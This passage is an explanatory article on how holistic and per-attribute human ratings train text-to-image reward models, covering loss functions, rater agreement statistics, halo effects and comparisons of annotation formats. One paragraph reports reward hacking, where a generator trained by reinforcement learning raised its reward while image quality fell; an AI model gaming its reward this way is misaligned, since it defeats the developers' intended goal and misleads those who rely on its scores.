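# Holistic and per-attribute human ratings as training signals for image reward models

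## How human judgements of images become a reward model

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. A separate model, called a reward model, takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a score for how good the picture is. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to pick the best of several pictures or to train the generator further. The judgements are broadly either holistic ratings, which give one overall verdict on an image, or per-attribute ratings, which give separate verdicts on qualities such as realism, beauty and prompt alignment (how well the image matches the prompt). Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, call these coarse-grained and fine-grained feedback, respectively. Which kind makes the better training signal depends on how consistently people answer, what the answers cost, and what a model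 can learn from them.

### One prompt, two images

Collins and colleagues use the example prompt "An owl family jumping around in the forest". A generator might return two images for this prompt. Image A looks like a photograph of three owls in soft light, all sitting still on a branch. Image B is a flat cartoon in which the owls leap from tree to tree, and one of them has a misshapen wing. What a developer learns from an annotator about these images depends on the elicitation format, meaning the question the annotator is asked and how the answer is recorded.

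The simplest format is an overall score. The annotator sees one image with its prompt and rates it on a Likert scale, an ordered rating scale that usually has five points. For example, image A might get a 4 and image B a 3. In a side-by-side comparison, the annotator sees both images and picks the better one, here A. A ranking extends this to more images. With two more candidates, C and D, the annotator might rank the four A, C, B, D. This ranking contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of M images contains M(M−1)/2. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) train on all the pairs at once in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*.

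In per-attribute rating, annotators score each quality of an image separately. The same annotator might give image A a 5 for realism, a 4 for beauty and a 2 for prompt alignment, since the picture doesn't show the jump described in the prompt. Image B might get 2, 3 and 5, respectively.

Unit-level annotation is even more fine-grained. The annotator strikes out the word "jumping" in the prompt for image A, circles the bad wing in image B, or answers a list of yes/no questions: Are there owls? Is there more than one? Are they jumping? Is this a forest? Counting the "yes" answers gives A three out of four for prompt alignment and B four out of four. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) computes one of its rewards from such questions, but without human annotators. A language model splits each prompt into questions,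 a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) answers them, and the share of "yes" answers is the score. The 10,000 training prompts produced 182,000 questions, about eighteen per prompt.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

These formats differ in two respects at once. A judgement can be absolute (one image against a scale) or comparative (one image against another). Separately, it can be holistic or per-attribute. Any combination is possible:

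| | Absolute | Comparative |
|---|---|---|
| **Holistic** | How good is this image for the prompt, from 1 to 5? | Which image is better? |
| **Per-attribute** | How realistic is this image, from 1 to 5? | Which image is more realistic? |

Human ratings can be absolute or comparative, and holistic or per-attribute, and researchers have used all four combinations. The human scores in Collins and colleagues are absolute and holistic, since nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it. The roughly 5 million votes behind the preference model of Ban and colleagues are comparative and holistic. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes LLaVA-Reward, which learns from pairs where one image was judged better than the other from a named perspective, so its data are comparative and per-attribute. The fourth combination,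 absolute scores for each attribute, is what most people mean by fine-grained feedback.

A study that compares five-point attribute scores with holistic side-by-side choices changes both what raters judge and how they record their judgements. Either change could cause a gap between the resulting models.

### Fitting a model to the judgements

Write r(x, c) for the score a reward model gives to image x under prompt c. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a loss as small as possible, the loss being a number that grows as the scores depart from what people said. For absolute judgements the usual loss is squared error:

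L = average of (r(x, c) − y)²

Here y is the human score and the average runs over all rated images. If the model predicts 3.5 for image A and the annotator gave it 4, that image adds 0.25 to the sum. A prediction of 2 would add 4, so large errors dominate. Kim and colleagues use the same loss on yes/no labels, with y equal to 1 when an image contains harmful content and 0 otherwise.

Comparisons supply no y. The standard way round this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

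P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give exactly one half. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made:

L = average of −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

where x_w is the winning image and x_l the losing one. Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The annotator did choose A, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the annotator chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31. Widening the gap to 2 brings the loss for the correct choice down to 0.13. Training thus pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice, and pushes less once they are already far apart. For rankings a developer can either break the order into pairs, as above,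 or use the more general Plackett-Luce models, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) lists beside Bradley-Terry.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two images. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a side-by-side choice doesn't indicate whether both images are good or both are poor. Absolute ratings do, provided that annotators use the scale in roughly the same way.

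A reward model's output can differ in form from the question that human raters answer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that many image reward models learn from pairs but then work as pointwise scorers, which take one image with its prompt and return a single number. This is convenient because both common uses of a reward model require such a number.

### Using the score

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out the two uses as formulas. The cheaper one is best-of-n selection: draw n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest r(x, c). With the scores above, the user gets image A and never sees B. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself so as to maximise

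average r(x, c) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

In this expression, p_θ is the generator being trained, p_ref is the generator before this training, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how much drift counts against the reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, showed one way to do this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They treated each step as a decision, rewarded only the finished image, and made the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. One of their rewards was an aesthetics predictor that the organisation LAION had fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

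A reward model's errors matter much more in reinforcement learning than in selection, because the generator can learn to produce whatever the model overrates. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev using only holistic preference models as the reward. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. Through this effect, called reward hacking, a small bias in the human labels can become a large one in the images.

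### Whether the answers can carry the weight

*SPHERE* (2025), a guide to designing evaluations, distinguishes two properties that matter for these labels, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, with the same rater at another time or with different raters. It is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If ten people are asked which of two owl pictures better follows the prompt, they might all choose the prettier one even though the other follows it better.

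*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several parts of validity, taken from Jacobs and Wallach, and two of them bear directly on image ratings. A measurement has content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of what it measures, so attribute scores fall short if the rating form omits an important attribute. A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts other things that it should, such as which image a user would keep.

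For reliability the simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, because raters who answered at random would often agree too. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the raters agree no more than chance would produce, and it falls below 0 if they disagree systematically. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example with two raters and ten items. Let the items be images, and let the question be whether each one matches its prompt. The table counts the images by the answers that the raters, Meg and Owen, gave:

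| | Owen: yes | Owen: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Meg: yes** | 1 image | 1 image |
| **Meg: no** | 3 images | 5 images |

Meg and Owen agree on six images out of ten, so their observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their twenty answers, fourteen are "no" and six are "yes", so the chance that two answers drawn at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means the two raters agree only slightly more than expected by chance. Content analysts commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

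On a Likert scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is milder than one between 1 and 5, and some versions of alpha weight disagreements by distance. The choice of version can change the result a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five observers rate newspaper articles on a four-point scale. For the same ratings, alpha was 0.76 when they treated the points as ordered and 0.48 when they treated them as unrelated categories. An alpha for image scores means little unless the researchers say which version they computed. Alpha is also computed for one variable at a time, so a form with eight attributes has eight alphas, and raters may hardly agree on one attribute even if the average alpha is respectable.

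Researchers usually evaluate a reward model trained on pairs by how often it gives the higher score to the image people preferred, with 50% as chance. When images are labelled good or bad, they often use ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. For example, if two good images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two bad ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the good image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a value of 0.5 is chance.

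### From attribute scores to one reward

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both need a single number, so a developer who collects attribute scores must combine them. The concept bottleneck reward model does this in two stages. In Collins and colleagues' notation, a function f maps the image and its prompt to M attribute scores, s¹ to s^M. A second function g, the aggregator, maps those scores to one reward, so the whole model is g(f(x)). They make g a weighted sum of the scores and train it after f. The M scores are the bottleneck, because the reward can reflect only what they capture about the image. Training requires attribute scores for f and overall judgements for g, so this design still needs holistic ratings unless someone sets the weights by hand.

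### The case for each format

Per-attribute ratings help a developer see why an image did well. A single vote for image A could reflect a taste for photographs, indifference to whether owls jump, or dislike of the bad wing, and the developer can't tell which. Su and colleagues link this ambiguity to a loss of skill at matching images with captions. They gave reward models an image and asked which of two captions was right. On Winoground, a test whose captions put the same things in different arrangements, the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 83.4% of the time. HPSv3, a reward model made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on over a million preference pairs, scored 66.9%, although it had become about ten points better at predicting human preferences. The ambiguous labels are probably not the whole cause. In a separate test on a smaller model, Su and colleagues used the same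 kind of preference data but trained the model's own "yes" probability instead of a new scoring layer. This preserved much more of the model's visual skill, but preference accuracy was two points lower.

Per-attribute scores can also be weighted differently for different uses. Collins and colleagues imagine a user who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation and less realistic ones for a T-shirt. In the earlier example, the scores for realism, beauty and prompt alignment were 5, 4 and 2 for image A and 2, 3 and 5 for image B. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the presentation, A gets 4.2 and B gets 2.8. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the T-shirt, A gets 3.1 and B gets 3.9. The higher-scoring image changes without any new ratings, which isn't possible with a model that learned only from overall judgements, because it has no attribute weights to adjust.

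A holistic rating costs less per image than a set of attribute ratings because it requires only one question. If every question costs the same, a budget of 1,200 answers covers overall scores for 1,200 images, or twelve attribute scores each for 100 images. Collins and colleagues found that the extra detail often did not make up for the smaller sample.

A holistic judgement also leaves the weighing to the person, who can take account of things that no one thought to put on the form. Weighing by formula is awkward. Ban and colleagues combined their preference score with two checklist scores and found that a plain weighted average worked poorly. They ended up with equal weights, but only after rescaling each score separately, switching off the penalty for unrequested content on prompts that invite invention, and cancelling any positive preference reward when a detector found a known exploit.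 A person choosing between two pictures makes such adjustments without being asked, but the choice doesn't record the reasons for them. Attribute ratings can recover those reasons only if people can judge the qualities separately, without a good impression of one raising the scores of the rest (the halo effect).

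## What attribute scores can tell when the attributes are linked

An annotator who scores realism, beauty and prompt alignment separately often gives all three similar scores. Whether the separate scores add anything to an overall rating depends on why they are similar. The attributes may tend to occur together in the images, the answer to one question may logically constrain the answer to another, or the rater may associate the attributes with each other. The value of one attribute can also depend on the level of another, but attributes linked only in this way needn't receive similar scores.

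### Four kinds of link

Suppose a developer pools pictures from an old generator and a new one. The new generator draws more realistic wings, more pleasant light and more accurate action, so its pictures should score higher on every attribute. Across the pooled images, the attribute scores will correlate, meaning they tend to rise and fall together, even if every rater judges each attribute perfectly. This correlation depends on the mixture of images. Among the new generator's pictures alone, it might be weak, or even negative if the most realistic ones tend to show owls sitting still when the prompt asks for action. A reward model trained on the pooled set could learn to treat realism as evidence of prompt alignment. This could mislead it in best-of-n selection, where all the candidates come from one generator.

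Other attributes depend on one another logically. An image can't show a blue motorcycle if it shows no motorcycle. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds this dependence into a method for checking images against prompts. As with the yes/no checklists described earlier, a language model writes the questions from the prompt. Here each question covers a single fact, and the model also records which questions make sense only after a "yes" to another. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the method skips the question about colour. Without this rule, the models answering the questions sometimes answer both that there is no motorcycle and that it is blue. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure in questions for human annotators.

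An image's score depends on how skipped questions are counted. Take the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" and five questions: is there a motorcycle, is it blue, are there doors, is their paint chipped, and is the motorcycle by the doors? An image that shows only chipped doors gets two yeses, one no and two skipped questions. Counting the skipped questions as failures gives 2 out of 5, which penalizes the image three times for one missing object. Leaving them out gives 2 out of 3. Duplicate questions also distort the count. For example, "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" both check the same fact. Cho and colleagues examined the questions for 30 prompts by hand and found that 65.4% of those from an earlier method, TIFA, were unique, compared with 97.5% of their own.

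The halo effect, by contrast, comes from the rater. Thorndike (1920) examined US Army ratings in which superiors scored officers on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, with emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently. In one officer's ratings of 137 cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar. He concluded that raters think of a person as generally good or generally inferior and let this feeling influence every score.

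Dependence in value concerns what people want from an image, whatever scores they give it. Many people like bright light in a cheerful scene and gloom in a frightening one, so a high score for brightness is good or bad depending on the mood. Decision theorists call the absence of such dependence preferential independence, a condition that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of its possible levels stays the same whatever levels the other attributes take. Suppose someone would give up a point of beauty for a point of realism when the image matches its prompt, but would refuse the same trade when it doesn't. Then beauty and realism, as a pair, fail the condition. If there are at least three attributes and every group of them meets it, then under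 some technical assumptions a sum can represent the person's preferences:

V = v₁(s¹) + v₂(s²) + … + v_M(s^M)

Here s¹ to s^M are the attribute levels, and each function v, which may be curved, turns a level into value. The usual aggregator, a weighted sum of raw scores, also assumes that these functions are straight lines. Because it adds each attribute's contribution separately, it can't represent a preference for gloom that applies only to frightening scenes.

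### A score in three parts

A simple model separates the rater's impression from the qualities of the image. Write the score that rater k gives to image i for attribute j as

s_ijk = t_ij + h_ik + e_ijk

The term t is the true level of the attribute in the image. The term h is the rater's general impression of the image, which has no subscript j because it shifts all the attribute scores equally. The term e is noise, drawn separately for each answer. The three terms are independent in this model. This is a simplification, since people presumably form better impressions of better images, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

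Suppose each score has a variance of 1, with 0.5 from the true attribute, 0.3 from the impression and 0.2 from noise. Suppose also that the true levels of any two attributes have a covariance of 0.4, because images that are good on one attribute tend to be good on others. One rater's scores for two attributes of the same image then correlate at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the rater scored the image again with the same impression but fresh noise, the two scores for each attribute would correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is the reliability of the score.

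In this example the true attributes correlate at 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 in the scores. The impression raises the observed correlation and noise lowers it, and here the noise has the larger effect. This may help explain an odd result in research on job ratings. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, note that several studies found true correlations higher than the observed ones. A modest correlation between attribute scores therefore doesn't prove that the raters judged each attribute separately.

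### A dependable total and a poor profile

Now let the form have four attributes, every pair of which correlates at 0.7, and take the average of the four scores. If whatever the scores have in common counts as signal, the reliability of the average is

4(0.7) / (1 + 3(0.7)) = 2.8/3.1 = 0.90

By most standards this is very good, and better than any single score. But the formula doesn't identify what the scores have in common. The average has a variance of 0.775, of which 0.4 comes from real quality that the attributes share and 0.3, nearly two fifths of the total, comes from the rater's impression (halo).

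The same correlations mean that the four scores repeat one another. One measure of the repetition is total correlation, the amount by which the information in the separate scores, added up, exceeds the information in all of them together. For normally distributed scores it equals

−½ log₂ det R

where R is the table of correlations between the attributes and det R is its determinant, which is 1 when the attributes are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become copies of one another. Here det R = 0.3³ × 3.1 = 0.084, and the total correlation is about 1.8 bits, a bit being the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. It may be easier to picture the annotator filling in the form from top to bottom. The first score predicts 49% of the variance in the second, the first two predict 58% of the variance in the third, and the first three predict 61% of the variance in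 the fourth. About 39% of the fourth score's variance is new, and more than half of this new part is noise.

What suffers is the profile, meaning the pattern of high and low scores within one image. A developer who wants to know whether an image is more realistic than it is beautiful needs the difference between two scores. For two attributes with a reliability of 0.8 that correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the difference is

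(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33

Subtracting one attribute score from the other removes the annotator's overall impression, which is useful, but it also removes the real quality that the two attributes share and leaves the noise from both scores. When an annotator gives an image 4 for realism and 3 for beauty, the one-point gap is more likely to reflect noise than a difference in the image. If the raters' noise is independent, averaging three raters raises the reliability of the difference to 0.60, and averaging nine raises it to 0.82 but requires nine times as many answers as using one rater.

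Reweighting also has less effect when the attribute scores are correlated. In the earlier owl example, the presentation and T-shirt weights ranked the two images differently. If the three scores were uncorrelated and equally variable, the two rewards would correlate at 0.56 and often rank images differently. If the scores were equally variable but correlated at 0.7, the rewards would correlate at 0.93 and usually rank images the same way. The two owl pictures had sharply opposed profiles, which are rarer when the attributes are more strongly correlated.

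### Telling halo from real correlation

Thorndike inferred a halo because the correlations looked too high to be true. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) thought that common sense was not enough to make this inference. Two traits may correlate because they really are alike or because one method measured both, and only a study with several traits and several methods can separate these explanations. In their invented example, two different traits correlate at 0.51 when a single method measures both and at 0.22 when each trait has its own method. They attributed the difference to sharing a method.

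They also applied this logic to real data, with discouraging results. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, not far below their reliabilities of about 0.8. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word test.

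For attribute ratings, each rater can play the part of a method. Campbell and Fiske suggest this reading for a 1937 study of halo in which ratings of one trait by different raters generally failed to correlate more highly than ratings of different traits by one rater. The invented numbers from the score model give the following correlations:

| | Same attribute | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
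| **One rater (same attribute scored twice)** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Two raters with unrelated impressions** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Two raters with the same impression** | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When the raters' impressions are unrelated, comparing Meg's score for realism with Owen's score for beauty removes the halo. The correlation between different attributes drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and this drop of 0.3 equals the variance of the impression.

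Researchers have made large comparisons of this type for job performance. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when colleagues did. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, which means that people who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the others.

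*Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a finding by Scullen and colleagues from 2000 that only 21–25% of the variance in job ratings reflects the person rated. The invented model above attributes 50% of the variance to the true attribute, so the job ratings suggest that its numbers aren't too pessimistic. Job ratings are an imperfect guide to image ratings, though, because a supervisor relies on months of memory while an annotator can see the whole image.

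The comparison between raters can miss a halo that the raters share, as the last row of the table shows. If Meg and Owen both like glossy pictures and let the gloss raise every score, their impressions coincide. The correlation between different attributes is then 0.7 both within a rater and between raters, so the test detects no halo, although the halo is as large as before. Agreement on each attribute also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A high Krippendorff's alpha can therefore be partly a product of halo, and averaging over more raters won't remove an impression that they all share. This is a serious problem for images because many people find the same pictures attractive. However, Campbell and Fiske observed that overlap between methods raises all the correlations between them together, so the gap between "same attribute" and "different attributes" (0.1 in both of the lower rows) still shows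 that the raters are picking up something specific to each attribute.

Detecting a shared halo takes an experiment. A researcher could take the picture of the sitting owls, improve its colours without touching the owls, and show the two versions to randomly chosen groups of raters who score prompt alignment. The prompt asks for jumping, which neither version shows, so if the prettier version gets a higher alignment score, the extra points must come from the raters. This works only when an edit can change one attribute without affecting the other. That is feasible for colour and prompt alignment, but much harder for beauty and realism, because a change in lighting may affect both.

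Correlations between attribute scores can't show on their own whether the attributes are really linked or only seem linked to raters. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review of the older research, argues that the usual halo statistics mix real and illusory links so thoroughly that applied researchers should stop reporting those statistics as outcomes. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, are more hopeful about the multitrait method. They accept that raw correlations mix real links with measurement error, and that the method's original guidelines came without significance tests. They propose asking several questions about each trait, estimating the correlations between the underlying traits with measurement error removed, and testing each guideline formally. An image rating form with one question per attribute doesn't provide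 the data for this.

Marsh and colleagues also warn against treating everything that varies by rater as error, a warning that is especially relevant to reward models. A rater's general impression makes a realism score less accurate, but it is very close to what a holistic rating is meant to capture. If the scores on a four-attribute form mostly reflect halo, the developer has paid for four measures of how much the rater likes the picture. Their average might predict the user's overall preference quite well, but each score would mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of the named attribute.

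### How much more a richer label can teach

It seems natural that labels with more detail should teach a model more per image. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, prove a version of this for labels that sort images into classes. A hard label names one class, such as "dog". A soft label gives a degree for every class, for example mostly dog, perhaps wolf, hardly cat. The proof counts how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a learner can read off the labels, where x, y and z are images or the centres of classes. With n images spread evenly over k classes, the counts are

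hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

For 100 images and ten classes, this gives 9,900 comparisons from hard labels and 54,000 from soft ones, because a hard label only puts one class ahead of the rest, while a soft label ranks all ten. Sucholutsky and colleagues also divide each count by the number of possible comparisons. On this measure, soft labels have their clearest advantage when there are few images per class, and the two kinds of label behave similarly once images greatly outnumber classes.

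The result assumes that a single centre represents each class, that the learner treats every comparison as correct and doesn't use geometry to infer others, and that the developer collects only one kind of label. The basic count also assumes that both kinds of label are equally noisy, which is doubtful when one of them is harder to give. Sucholutsky and colleagues allow for unequal noise by multiplying each count by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of wrong comparisons. This correction overstates the value of noisy labels. At ε = 0.5 the comparisons are random and carry no information, but the formula still counts half of them.

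Soft labels were also partly redundant. In simulations, far fewer numbers than one per class worked as well, so asking only about the few most relevant classes for each image was often more efficient. In tests on real photographs with eight training images per class, the prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 2.20 with hard labels and 2.12 with the best human soft labels. Spreading some of each hard label's weight evenly over the other classes, with no further human input, gave an error of 2.13. With 80 images per class, the errors were 1.80, 1.67 and 1.71, in the same order. Much of the gain therefore came from softening the labels, and less from the information people had added.

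Collins and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that attribute ratings will help most when examples are few. But what holds for classes doesn't automatically hold for attributes. If raters rank a set of images in the same order for realism and for beauty, the second ranking adds no new comparisons, even if the formula counts more. The halo effect makes such duplicate rankings more likely, and it breaks the assumption of equal noise if it affects attribute questions more than the overall question.

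### Adding up attributes or judging the whole

Even a modest amount of separate information could be useful if people are poor at combining attributes in their heads. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that they are. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee rated applicants to a graduate programme in psychology, and the faculty later rated the students who were admitted. The committee's average rating correlated at 0.19 with the faculty ratings, while an equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college correlated at 0.48. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

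A study by Einhorn, which Dawes describes, is closer to the choice between holistic and per-attribute ratings. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at integrating it.

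Equal weights can do so well partly because most sensible sets of weights produce similar rankings when attributes correlate. The presentation and T-shirt rewards were nearly the same for this reason. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per attribute to beat equal weights on new data. A form with twelve attributes would therefore need overall ratings for about 180 to 240 images.

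Dawes also describes a procedure that resembles the concept bottleneck reward model. Researchers fit a weighted sum to a judge's own overall verdicts, then use the sum in place of the judge. In a study of psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality tests, the fitted sum did better than the psychologist in 26 of 29 cases, probably because it keeps the judge's general policy and drops the day-to-day inconsistency. In another study, loan officers did slightly better than the models fitted to them, correctly classifying 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, against 72% for the models. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed this result for most of the officers.

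One objection, which Harford (2026) raises in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, is that choosing the variables already puts some expertise into the model. Dawes agreed that a model can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for. He added that the sums work well when a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. Grades and test scores plausibly meet this condition. Ratings of how bright or disturbing an image is may not, because gloom can improve a frightening scene.

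Images also lack an outcome like survival time, which made Einhorn's result so clear because doctors' judgements could be checked against it. The usual target for an image reward model is itself an overall human judgement. The Oregon study is the better parallel because its sum predicted other people's later verdicts. The corresponding test for images is whether a weighted sum of one rater's attribute scores predicts other users' choices better than that rater's overall score does.

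## Experiments on how consistently people answer each format

A weighted sum of attribute scores and a single overall score both depend on how consistently people answer the questions. Few early studies of image generators checked this. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, 20 of which included a human evaluation. Only four of those 20 stated how many people rated each image, and none reported agreement among the annotators. Newer experiments have asked people to judge the same images in more than one format. Annotators usually agree more when the question is narrow and concrete, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated agreement.

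### Wording, raters and prompts

Rewording a scale can change agreement a lot even when the format stays the same. Otani and colleagues tried two wordings of a five-point scale on 200 captioned images, half of them real photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. One version used ordinary Likert labels. The other labeled prompt alignment with more exact quantities, and asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real instead of asking about its general quality. Krippendorff's alpha was higher with the second version, rising from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism. The gain for realism may come partly from asking a narrower question.

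The choice of annotators mattered even more. With the better wording, crowdworkers whose only qualification was a good approval record reached an alpha of 0.10 for alignment and 0.11 for realism. Workers whom Amazon's crowdsourcing platform had certified as "Masters" reached 0.44 and 0.53. The less consistent group also worked faster, with a median of 12 seconds per image against the Masters' 25, and gave higher scores, rating Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 for realism on average against the Masters' 2.65.

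Alpha also depends on the images. In Otani and colleagues' main experiment, which used only Masters, alpha for alignment was 0.48 on everyday captions and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For realism it was 0.41 and 0.13. They attribute the drop to DrawBench's difficulty. Another likely cause is that only the everyday set included real photographs. The chance disagreement in alpha's formula grows as scores spread out, so adding obviously real pictures can raise alpha even if the raters judge no more carefully.

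Agreement also depends on the content of the question. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators judged whether 600 images satisfied each element of their prompts, with three annotators per image. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73 for elements the prompt required and 0.60 for elements it ruled out. All three annotators agreed on 88% of the required elements and 70% of the ruled-out ones. Because agreement varies this much within a single format, an alpha from one study is a poor benchmark for a different format in another study.

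### Four formats for prompt alignment

A fair comparison of formats needs the same images and the same pool of raters for each format. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, ran the largest such comparison so far. They generated images with four models and had 40 raters judge them in four formats, with three raters for each judgement. This produced about 108,000 answers and took 2,675 hours.

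All four formats measured prompt alignment. In the Likert format, raters scored how consistent the image was with the prompt from 1 to 5. In the word-level format, they clicked each prompt word that the image failed to match. In the yes/no format, they answered questions from the method of Cho and colleagues described earlier. In the side-by-side format, they chose the image that matched the prompt better. Raters could answer "unsure" in every format. The Likert score is an overall score for alignment alone, so the experiment compares coarse and fine ways of judging that one attribute and doesn't compare holistic ratings of an image with ratings of several attributes.

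Wiles and colleagues used two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. They drew one set from existing datasets, with some prompts running to several hundred characters. For the other they mostly used a language model to write prompts that each test a particular skill, such as counting or colour. Alpha for the three formats that score one image at a time was as follows:

| | Likert | Word-level | Yes/no |
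|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing prompts** | | | |
| Imagen | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Muse | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| SD1.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Skill prompts** | | | |
| Imagen | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Muse | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SD1.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Agreement is higher with word-level marks than with the Likert scale in seven of the eight rows, and higher with yes/no questions than with Likert in six. On the skill prompts, the advantage is at least 0.10 in every row. On the existing prompts, yes/no questions average only slightly higher than Likert (0.66 against 0.64), and only because Likert agreement collapsed on one generator, SD1.5. Without SD1.5, Likert averages 0.73 and yes/no questions 0.66. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the low quality of SD1.5's images caused the collapse, although raters from the same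 pool agreed reasonably well on those images in the other two formats.

Raters agreed least in the side-by-side format. Its alpha averaged 0.45 on the existing prompts and 0.55 on the skill prompts, and it was below 0.5 in six of the twelve comparisons between generators. When two images match the prompt about equally well, raters may choose different ones even if they would all give both images a 4. Some versions of alpha also treat a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a small disagreement, but treat "left" and "right" as a complete one. These two effects could explain the low agreement even if comparing is easier than scoring, as Otani and colleagues believed.

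Raters were also unsure more often with the finer formats. On the skill prompts, 2–4% of Likert ratings were "unsure", compared with 18–26% of word-level marks and 30–33% of answers to yes/no questions. A rater can give a picture 4 out of 5 without deciding whether a sculpture in it counts as "futuristic", but has to consider that question when marking the word itself. If the alphas leave out unsure answers, they measure agreement only on the words and questions that raters felt able to judge, which would make the finer formats look more consistent than they are.

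### When more raters are cheaper than a finer format

Averaging several raters also makes a score more reliable, so a finer format has to compete with simply collecting more Likert ratings. The formula used earlier for averaging four attribute scores works for raters too. If one rater has reliability α, the average of m raters has

mα / (1 + (m − 1)α)

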